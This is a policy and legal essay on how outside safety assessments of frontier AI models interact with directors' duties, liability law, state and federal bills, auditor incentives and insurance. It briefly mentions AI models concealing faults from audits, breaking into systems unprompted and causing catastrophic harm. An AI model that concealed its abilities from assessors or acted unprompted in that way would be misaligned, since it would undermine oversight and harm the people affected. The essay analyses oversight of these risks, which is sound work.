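Favourable assessments that stayed in a safety team's files would do just as little to protect an AI developer's directors. They would protect directors much better if the board received them regularly and the minutes showed directors asking what managers had done about each problem. Official approval doesn't replace this oversight. US regulators had certified Boeing's 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, but in 2021 the Court of Chancery let stockholders proceed with a claim that Boeing's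 directors had failed to monitor safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

Directors who receive an alarming assessment and do nothing about it are in a worse position than if they had never seen it, because stockholders can argue that they knowingly ignored a warning. But a board that chooses not to ask for an assessment risks the other kind of *Caremark* claim, that the directors made no effort to find out.

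*Caremark* claims usually succeed only where the company broke the law. Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to spot an ordinary business risk, so the directors of a developer that released a dangerous but legal model might have a good defence. New state laws weaken that defence by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The fines are small for companies of this size, but a board that ignored repeated violations could face a *Caremark* claim for a much larger sum.

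### Four degrees of legal effect

Lawmakers can give an assessment anything from no legal effect to complete protection:

| Legal effect | What a court does with a favourable assessment |
|---|---|
| None | Disregards it, for example because the claim does not depend on care |
| Admissible evidence | Weighs it along with everything else |
| Rebuttable presumption | Must conclude that the developer took reasonable care, unless the injured person brings enough evidence against that |
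| Immunity | Dismisses the claim, even if the developer was careless |

Rebuttable presumptions vary widely in strength. The weakest require the injured person only to produce some evidence of carelessness, which anyone suing for negligence has to do already. At the other extreme, a Texas law presumes that a drug company is not liable for inadequate warnings if federal regulators approved them, and a patient can rebut this only in a few listed ways, such as by showing that the company misled the regulators. In 2012, a federal appeals court narrowed that exception by requiring that the regulators themselves had found they were misled, so for most patients the presumption now works much like immunity.

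A developer's protection therefore depends on what an injured person must prove to rebut the presumption. If ordinary evidence of carelessness is enough, a jury can still find that the assessor did poor work. If the injured person has to prove that the developer deceived the assessor, a careless assessment protects an honest developer as well as a careful assessment does.

### Laws already in force or on the way

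None of the main state laws on frontier AI makes a favourable assessment a defence against claims by injured people. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose how far outside evaluators helped assess a new model's risks, but it does not require them to use any. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, described it as a move away from liability and towards transparency. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said developers would face fines for breaking the commitments in their frameworks.

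SB 53 might still help injured people. Under California's general rules of evidence, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a law meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm they suffered, and the violation caused that harm. Someone injured after a developer ignored its own framework could try to use this presumption. The developer would reply that SB 53 is about disclosure and sets no standard of care, which is a serious objection.

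New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements, as does Illinois's SB 315, which also requires outside audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that these audits will be annual, will start in 2028, and are the first that any state has required. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compared the state laws with an early federal draft and found that Illinois had no system for licensing auditors. A developer there will have to buy an audit, but the audit creates no presumption in the developer's favor, so a jury can give little weight to a careless one.

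Connecticut is experimenting with independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers or products. OLR's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), a summary by the legislature's research office, describes a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs. They would check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, and a policy institute would evaluate the results. The state senate amendment that added the pilot also removed a separate "safe harbor program". Weil describes the pilot as some help in court but not a full shield, which places it somewhere between admissible evidence and a rebuttable presumption. Virginia considered licensing IVOs in 2026, but according to FPF it decided only to study the idea.

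The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than California in one respect. Developers that sign it agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose the most serious risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Developers can use the code to show regulators that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but signing it is not conclusive proof and does not protect them from claims by injured people.

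### California's SB 813 and Dean Ball's proposal

The best-known American proposal to reward certification with legal protection is Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball, a policy writer, suggested that the government license private bodies to certify developers that volunteered. Certified developers would be immune only from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. If a customer used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, for example, the victims could sue the customer but not the developer. The immunity would not cover a model that broke into a stranger's systems without anyone telling it to, because no customer would have misused the model.

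California's SB 813, which failed to pass, built on similar ideas. The state would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. That protection would have been at least as strong as a rebuttable presumption.

Ball has also written in favour of ordinary liability law. One aim of Ball's draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, is to "clarify and reinforce the common law", meaning the law that judges develop case by case, including negligence. This is compatible with protecting developers from claims over what their customers do, since developers can still be answerable for their own carelessness.

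### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four colleagues from both parties (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

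The bill has made little progress since then. It went to two House committees, including Energy and Commerce. In mid-September, Energy and Commerce chair Brett Guthrie would not say when his committee would vote on a bipartisan AI proposal and suggested that it might not be until next year, according to Mark (2026) in *No AI regulation until next year*. A day later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, must start again.

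The FRONTIER Act's strictest rules would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO to assess its safety framework, management and precautions, including for models it uses only internally. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who strongly supports the bill, points out that a company could escape these rules by spending well over $10 billion before earning any revenue. Smaller developers would need only an annual audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks, and the auditor would not need a licence.

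For the largest developers, the process would work like this:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, a senior official at the IVO signs an opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
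4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the opinion to the Commerce Department and publishes the report with any permitted redactions.

A developer could not hide a bad report, because the government would receive it on the same day as the developer. But the bill does not stop an IVO from discussing its findings with the developer before the report is final, so some criticism could still be removed at that stage, as it can with a fairness opinion.

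### What "adequate" means in the bill

The signed opinion must address a quite different question from the one a jury would decide. Under the FRONTIER Act, precautions are adequate if they ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

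A model with expected benefits of $100 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster would have an expected harm of $20 billion, so it would pass a test that compares expected benefits with expected harm. If a $1 billion safeguard would cut the chance of disaster to half a percent, it would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, and a developer that left it out would be negligent under Hand's test. But an IVO could correctly sign an opinion that the developer's precautions were adequate, because the benefits outweighed the risk even without the safeguard.

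A favourable opinion under this definition should therefore carry little weight in a negligence case. A later law that treated the opinion as grounds for presuming reasonable care would make it much more dangerous, because the presumption could protect a developer that left out a cheap and effective precaution.

The definition also gives the IVO wide discretion, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and a model's future benefits are almost as hard to predict. An IVO that wants to keep a client could choose optimistic figures for both to reach a favourable answer, much as a bank can choose a convenient discount rate. The bill limits this by requiring each IVO to get its methods approved in advance and by letting the Commerce Department order extra assessments to check an IVO's findings.

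### What happens to a verifier that gets it wrong

An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the bill's standard, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO therefore has a strong reason to put the problems it finds in writing. It may also have a reason to list every fault it can think of, which could make the important warnings harder to find.

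Losing its licence would be a severe penalty for an IVO, but the Commerce Department would first have to conclude that the developer's precautions were inadequate. A disaster would not prove this on its own, because a model that met the standard could still have had a 1 percent chance of causing one. The absence of a disaster would show even less about whether the precautions were adequate. If the department seldom examined models that had caused no trouble, an IVO could be careless for years without losing its licence.

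Injured people would have little legal recourse against an IVO. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct. The bill's definition of that term comes from the law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and treatments. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowing it had no justification, and in disregard of an obvious danger that made harm very likely. The injured person must prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case.

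The exception covers only death and serious physical injury. If an AI cyberattack destroyed $5 billion of data but injured nobody, the victims could not sue the IVO, even if it had approved the model in return for a bribe. The IVO could lose its licence, and prosecutors might charge it under other laws. Investment banks have less protection. RBC was held liable in the Rural/Metro case, although the stockholders had lost only money.

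There is a reasonable argument for protecting IVOs from liability. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff could never pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, and might refuse to assess the most dangerous models if one mistake could bankrupt it. But if an IVO has complete immunity for careless work, it has little reason to be careful beyond keeping its licence and its reputation. Congress could have capped an IVO's liability for negligence instead of removing it.

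### What the bill leaves of the developer's own liability

The FRONTIER Act has no clause that reduces a developer's liability to people it injures. It would prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers about safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, but it preserves "generally applicable" state laws that do not target AI developers. Negligence law is probably the clearest example. A favourable opinion from an IVO would therefore remain evidence that a jury could reject.

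An unfavourable opinion would be powerful evidence against the developer. The bill sets no fine for rejecting an IVO's recommendations, though it requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. A developer that went ahead despite an unfavourable opinion would have put its reasons in writing, and the IVO would have signed a statement that those reasons were not good enough. Both would have to keep the full report and its supporting material for at least five years. The public could not get these papers through a freedom of information request, but nothing in the bill prevents an injured person from demanding them in a lawsuit. If the opinion reached the board, it would also be an obvious warning under *Caremark*.

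The bill's effect on the state laws is less clear. Hashim (2026), a journalist who covers AI policy, writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. King writes only that it would take precedence over new state laws. The text bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations", and a court could read "new" to include or exclude those three laws.

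That wording could stop states from requiring stricter audits while still letting them reward developers for passing weak ones. A law like SB 813 would impose no obligation, since it only offers protection to developers that volunteer. A state that wanted to attract AI companies could try to make every favourable IVO opinion create a legal presumption in the developer's favour.

### Anthropic's draft bill

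In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the draft would have to report it within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

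The evaluators in Anthropic's draft would need no licence, unlike IVOs under the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim reports that they could certify themselves as qualified. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. King describes competition under the FRONTIER Act more favourably, writing that no developer would choose an IVO known to be slow, incompetent or expensive. But a careful assessor is often slower and more expensive than a careless one, so this competition creates the same pressure that Bullock fears. King relies on the threat of losing a licence to limit that pressure, a threat the evaluators in Anthropic's draft would not face.

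Anthropic's draft bill apparently leaves liability law unchanged. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, as writing that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and that its threshold for dangerous models "does not absolve companies of liability". If he is right, an assessment would be ordinary evidence under this bill too.

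The draft would have a larger effect on attempts to stop a model before it does harm. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. According to Hashim, the draft would also prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Injured people could still seek compensation afterwards, but that would be of limited use if the damage were more than the developer could pay. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the parts on state law, partly to make clear that states could still set standards for independent evaluators.

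### Approval as a shield by another route

A law can end up protecting companies from liability without offering them a safe harbor. Cimino defended the idea of overriding some state laws by pointing to the federal rules for high-risk medical devices, which bar states from imposing safety "requirements" that differ from the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst during his heart operation. Federal regulators had approved the device, and the US Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that a jury verdict for negligence would itself be a state requirement.

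An AI developer could make the same argument under the FRONTIER Act, claiming that a jury was imposing its own rule about how to assess catastrophic risk. The argument should be harder to win, because the bill expressly preserves generally applicable laws and a private IVO's opinion is not a government approval. But the bill does not mention negligence by name, and adding that the Act does not affect claims for injuries would remove the doubt.

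| Law or proposal | Role of outside assessment | Effect when an injured person sues the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Developers disclose how far they used outsiders | Ordinary evidence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Ordinary evidence |
| Connecticut pilot | Up to five approved verifiers | Some help in court, short of a full shield |
| EU code of practice | External evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions | No shield, though it helps show compliance to regulators |
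| California SB 813 (failed) | Voluntary certification | Rebuttable presumption or stronger |
| Ball's proposal | Voluntary certification | Immunity for customers' misuse |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Periodic assessment by registered evaluators | Ordinary evidence, by the company's account |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVO reports at least every six months | Ordinary evidence |

### Should assessments earn protection?

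Supporters of liability protection argue that developers would otherwise avoid assessments. A company that invites outsiders to look for faults creates a record that injured people can use against it, while a competitor that skips assessment has no such record. Lawyers may reasonably advise a developer against commissioning a report it cannot control. If certification brought some protection, more developers would volunteer, and assessors would find problems that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

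This argument is good while assessments are voluntary, but it is much weaker once a law requires them, as Illinois has done and the FRONTIER Act would do, because every large developer then has to create the record. Developers might still tell a compulsory assessor as little as possible. To discourage this, the FRONTIER Act would fine them up to $1 million a day for refusing access and require the IVO to report any important limit on what it saw.

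Supporters also want certainty because, under negligence law, a developer learns only after an accident whether its precautions were good enough. Jurors who have just heard about a disaster may struggle to judge fairly how likely it had seemed beforehand, and fifty states could reach different answers about the same model. Delaware protects directors partly for similar reasons, but the stockholders who lose money because of that leniency at least chose to invest, unlike a hospital that loses its records to an AI agent.

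Giving developers certainty also means fixing a standard while the technology changes. A jury in 2028 can ask whether a developer should have used a safeguard invented in 2027, but a certificate issued under methods the government approved in 2026 might not account for that safeguard. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by requiring IVOs to keep their methods up to date and withdraw findings that are no longer valid, but this means developers can rely less on the certificate.

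In 1986, as lawsuits were driving companies out of the childhood vaccine market, Congress sharply limited claims against the manufacturers. In exchange, it created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Neither SB 813 nor Ball's proposal included a comparable fund, so some victims of a certified model could have been left with no one able to pay them.

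## What would make an outside assessment evidence of care?

A favourable assessment is evidence of care only if a careless developer would probably have received a worse one. That depends largely on who chooses, pays and checks the assessor. Economists have tested all three in a randomised experiment at factories in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must send the regulator an environmental audit every year. Traditionally, the factories chose and paid their own auditors. The rules for auditors looked strict on paper: they had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

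But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably making up at least some of their readings. Some of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they couldn't do accurate work at a profit, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report the researchers wrote for one of their funders.

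Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they worked with the regulator to try something different. They split 473 plants at random into two groups and left one group under the old system for two years. For the other group they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
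- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this kind themselves, so they had no business to lose.
- In the second year they paid for accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, which allowed the researchers to compare the two groups:

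| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore can't be due to better auditors joining the new system.

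Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary) at plants under the new system, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping their readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

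The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeating an auditor's readings achieves little if a plant can still hire the most lenient auditor, and a higher fee achieves little if nobody checks the work.

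A parallel experiment more than doubled the number of government inspections at some plants. In the preliminary analysis, the regulator issued more warnings to those plants but few extra penalties, and pollution did not fall significantly. More testing of AI models could be just as ineffective if nobody acts on the results.

### What may not carry over to AI

The colleges could catch a false report because they could measure the same chimney a few days later. Nobody can similarly measure the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. A second assessor could still check facts, such as whether the first one ran the tests it described or how many employees answered a survey. Paying for accuracy would work for those facts but not for an overall judgment of risk, which might never be proved right or wrong.

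The number of assessments also affects how likely an assessor is to be checked. An audit team in Gujarat could take on 15 plants a year and visit each three times. If each of those 45 visits has a 20 percent chance of being repeated, the team is almost certain to have some of its work checked. At the same rate, an AI assessor that completes four reviews a year would have a 41 percent chance of having none of them checked. But with so few reviews, an overseer could repeat the important parts of every one.

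Gujarat's regulator could also penalise the plants. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them. An accurate report about an AI developer would have less effect if no regulator could or would penalise the company.

False reporting may also be a smaller problem among AI assessors to begin with. The researchers studied small private audit firms. They suspected that the large, mostly non-profit institutions that audit Gujarat's biggest plants cared more about their reputations and had less reason to lie. METR is more like those institutions than like a firm selling audits below cost. Commercial assessors that compete on price might behave more like the small firms.

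### Taking the choice away from the developer

The AI proposal closest to the Gujarat reform is a shared fund that would choose and pay the assessors. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that each developer contribute about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put this contribution at $10 million to $50 million for a top company. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more, so even a $10 million contribution could pay for several.

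A fund would largely prevent assessor shopping, because a developer could not replace a strict assessor with a lenient one. But the assessor would still need the developer's cooperation, and a developer that disliked its assessor could answer questions slowly or share very little. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives its highest grade of independence only to auditors that someone other than the developer appoints and pays, and that have enforceable access rights.

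The fund would also need some independence. Koivula and Tlaie want a non-profit to run it, but suggest that the first money come from the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers founded. If contributions were voluntary, a company could stop paying after a harsh report. A compulsory levy would prevent that. King notes that the FRONTIER Act would let each of the largest developers choose its own licensed verifier. The old Gujarat system had the same feature, and it was the first one the experiment removed.

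Fixed fees only remove the reward for a favourable answer, and studies of banks' contingent fees suggest that this may not achieve much on its own. The fee must also cover the cost of the work. If the researchers in Gujarat had fixed it at 15,000 rupees, auditors would still have had to invent readings or lose money.

An assessor can also depend too heavily on one client. According to Brundage and colleagues, other professions often start to worry when a client provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. An assessor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least ten clients to keep each at 10 percent, and there may not be ten willing to hire it. Koivula and Tlaie want developers to change assessors periodically, as British listed companies must change auditors. Gujarat already had such a rule, but it helped little while plants could choose the replacement.

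### What the report should reveal

A right to publish prevents a developer from burying a bad report. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default. The UK AI Security Institute, summarising that advice, notes an exception for details that could help someone build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or get around a model's safeguards. The exception is reasonable, but a developer could stretch it to cover embarrassing facts. Brundage and colleagues propose that an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions. They also want the company's board to receive the full report, and the auditor to confirm that any public summary is fair.

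The right to publish doesn't help if an assessment ends before there is a report. A public register that listed each assessment before it started would make the abandoned ones visible. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could also record their questions and criteria in advance, as scientists often do. A developer would then find it harder to narrow the question after seeing an early result it disliked.

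Stating the limits on the assessor's access reduces false reassurance, but a developer might accept that disclosure if the limits hid a serious fault. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

Their four AI Assurance Levels list the faults that each kind of audit could miss. A level-one audit can't detect gaps between a company's documents and what its staff do. They expect auditors to detect "negligence and sloppiness in safety practices" only at level two and above. If they are right, a favourable level-one report is weak evidence of care, because a careless company with good paperwork could get the same report.

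### When the model changes

An assessment should lapse when the model changes enough to make the findings unreliable. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model version, its safety settings and how customers will access it, and to specify which changes would require a new review. Deciding which changes matter is difficult because even a small update can alter a model's behaviour, but a full review of every update would overwhelm assessors.

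Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that findings from tests of a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways to get around its safeguards. Findings about how a company makes decisions last longer. They cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases, so a developer assessed every six months would often release a new model between reports.

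Manheim and colleagues argue that auditors should examine both a company's finished models and how it builds them. Tests of a finished model may not reveal, for example, that someone has tampered with its training data.

### Checking the assessor

Even a moderate overlap in reviewers' mistakes makes a second review much less useful. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10 percent of serious faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same fault only 1 percent of the time. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, the figure is much higher:

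Chance that both miss a fault = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 5.5 percent

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* applies this concern to AI systems that audit other AI systems. If the auditor and the system it audits use the same underlying model, as METR's assistants and some of OpenAI's agents did, they probably share blind spots. A second reviewer should therefore use a different model where possible and look for what the first reviewer missed. Rewarding it for each fault it finds could encourage it to report trivial ones, so someone must still judge which faults matter.

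An overseer could make these checks routine. Brundage and colleagues suggest that their proposed "auditor of auditors" hire a separate auditor to repeat an audit with the same access. The overseer's board would include many people from outside both the AI industry and the auditing business, so that neither could easily control it. Such a body would address the worry that nobody punishes careless assessors. But if two competent assessors disagree about the risk of a catastrophe, the overseer may not be able to tell which is right. It could more easily penalise an assessor that skipped tests or failed to report that the developer had refused access.

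### Should insurers choose the assessors?

Weil argues that all these arrangements lack someone who loses money when an assessment is wrong. Instead of paying verifiers, he would require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay the resulting claims, so it would have a reason to hire good assessors and listen to them. It could also refuse to cover developers unless they fixed the faults the assessors found. Developers would get no legal immunity.

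Weil thinks the history of Underwriters Laboratories supports insurance over private certification, although defenders of certification often cite the laboratory, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they had to pay when buildings burned down and needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. The laboratory earned its reputation while it answered to those insurers, rather than to the manufacturers who pay for its tests today.

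Car insurance is a closer comparison for AI. US insurers fund an institute that rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians have no say in which cars other people buy, but an insurer may have to pay if one of those cars injures them. An AI developer's insurer would similarly have a reason to care about harm to companies that had never dealt with the developer.

Critics object that insurers have no long record of AI accidents on which to base prices. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had long accident records for either, and that they could charge more where evidence was limited. Developers that made their models easier to evaluate would then pay less.

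He concedes that insurance would not price the most extreme risks properly. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion to pay claims. A 5 percent yearly chance of a $1 billion accident would cost it an average of $50 million a year, all of which it would include in the premium. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe causes an average of $1 billion of harm a year. But the insurer could pay at most $10 billion, so that risk would cost it an average of $10 million a year, and the premium would cover only 1 percent of the expected harm.

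Weil proposes further measures for these risks. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as US nuclear operators do, and courts could award extra damages after near misses. He also argues that precautions against ordinary accidents, such as containing models during tests, would help prevent catastrophes. This is plausible for containment and security but less convincing for a model that behaves well for years and then causes a disaster, because no smaller claims would have warned the insurer.

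Supporters of licensed verifiers, including King, reply that the threat of losing a licence disciplines verifiers too. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this model, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". Weil answers that a government with enough expertise to police verifiers would have little need for them. This seems too strong, because checking a sample of someone's work takes far fewer experts than doing all of it.

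Licences and insurance both punish an assessor most reliably after something has visibly gone wrong, which may be too late to prevent a catastrophe. They could also work together. Weil thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to add an insurance requirement.

### Four questions before a release

Even a good assessor can't make a board pay attention. In *Howard v. Shay*, the court required pension trustees to investigate their expert, provide complete information and make certain that they had good reason to rely on the advice. A board deciding whether to release an AI model could ask similar questions:

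1. Is the assessor qualified to answer this question, and free to give an unwelcome answer? The board should know who chose the assessor, which others the company considered, and what the assessor would lose by criticising the company.
2. What did the company give the assessor, and what did it hold back? Directors should ask whether the assessor tested the version that customers will use, and whether staff left out any worrying results.
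3. Does the report justify this release? Directors should read the whole report and question the assessor without managers in the room. If serious doubts remain, they should ask someone else to review the work.
4. What finding would have stopped the release?

The fourth question goes beyond *Howard v. Shay*. If the company would have released the model whatever the assessor found, the assessment did not inform the decision to release it. The assessment might still have led to better safeguards, but it isn't evidence that the company considered holding the model back.

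Before the results arrive, the board should write down what would make it delay the release, since it is easy to decide afterwards that a bad result was acceptable. For example, it might delay if the model can break into a well-defended network without help, or if the assessor can't test the final version. Some of these criteria will turn out to be poor, because a test may become too easy or measure the wrong thing. The board can change them, but it should record why and ask the assessor whether the reason is sound. It should also say who can stop the release, because the criteria will have little effect if an executive can quietly ignore them.

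Directors are unlikely to have time to check all this themselves. Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit team that reports directly to the board and whose work includes checking whether managers follow the company's rules for approving a release. These auditors would see more than most outsiders, but they might hesitate to criticise their employer. Adding outside specialists would reduce that problem.

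### Two boards with the same report

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have built similar models and receive identical reports. The assessor had ten days with each model and found no evidence that it could carry out a long cyberattack unaided. It could not explain three of its 40 test results, and it did not test the model with internet access, which customers will have. Both companies eventually release their models, but they keep very different records:

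| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the assessment | A contract and a planned release date | Board minutes listing the findings that would delay the release |
| Choice of assessor | An email calling the assessor "quick and easy to work with" | A comparison of three candidates, with their experience and conflicts of interest |
| Information shared | No list | A list of what the assessor received and what the company withheld, with reasons |
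| Board discussion | A one-page summary and a ten-minute item in the minutes | The full report, directors' questions and the assessor's answers |
| Unexplained results | No mention | A second team's finding that two were harmless and one revealed a fault |
| Decision | Release on the planned date | A three-week delay to fix the fault and test the model with internet access |
| After release | A press statement that independent experts had reviewed the model | Monitoring reports, and a date for the next assessment |

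Alder used the report as cover, while Birch used it to find out what it still needed to know. A law that rewarded any favourable report would treat them alike. A rebuttable presumption could distinguish between them if an injured person could use Alder's minutes to rebut it.

A company could fake some of Birch's record by having its lawyers give directors a list of intelligent questions and write up the answers. Birch's three-week delay and the repair are more convincing, because the company had to give something up for them. A court could also look at earlier releases. If a board had approved 20 models in a row without delaying or changing any of them, its careful minutes would be less persuasive.

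If the repair failed, a victim could also use Birch's record against it in court, so Birch's lawyers might have preferred a thinner record like Alder's. A sensible law would not reward a company for keeping a thinner record.

### When a pass is not enough

A favourable assessment lowers the estimated risk, but the remaining risk may still be too high if the loss would be irreversible. Suppose a board initially estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance that its model would cause a particular disaster, and an assessment would pass 95 percent of safe models and 30 percent of dangerous ones. If the model passes, the estimated risk falls to about 1 in 3,200.

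If the disaster would cost $5 billion and the company could pay for the damage, the expected loss is now about $1.6 million. If it would cost $2 trillion, the expected loss is about $630 million. Suppose three more months of testing would catch 80 percent of the dangerous models that had passed, at a cost of $300 million in delayed benefits. The extra testing would prevent only about $1.3 million of expected loss in the first case, but about $500 million in the second. The same favourable report could therefore justify releasing the model in the first case and waiting in the second.

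Even these figures understate the difference, because a company can compensate people and correct its mistakes after a $5 billion accident but can't do either for people who have died. After a large enough catastrophe, there might also be no working courts or insurers to help the survivors.

To bring the risk down from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the board would need an assessment that dangerous models passed only about once in 1,000 attempts. A level-one audit is unlikely to be that reliable if, as Brundage and colleagues warn, it can miss deliberate concealment and abilities that only skilled testers would uncover. If no available assessment can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the careful choice is not to release the model in that form, however many assessments it has passed.

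The board may be able to choose a form of release that it can reverse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can start with a few customers, watch what happens and withdraw the model if necessary. That limits some dangers, though it can't undo harm already done. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy them and the company can't take them back. Weil lists a switch to publishing the weights among the changes that should make an insurer reassess the developer. Likewise, a board deciding whether to publish the weights should not rely on an assessment of the hosted model.

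Waiting also delays the good a model might do, such as helping doctors or protecting computer networks, and a board can always think of one more test. A competitor might also release a similar model first, in which case the delay would prevent less harm. Directors should take that possibility seriously, but they need evidence that the competitor's model would create the same danger. Even then, releasing a second dangerous model could add to the risk, especially if the competitor has better safeguards.
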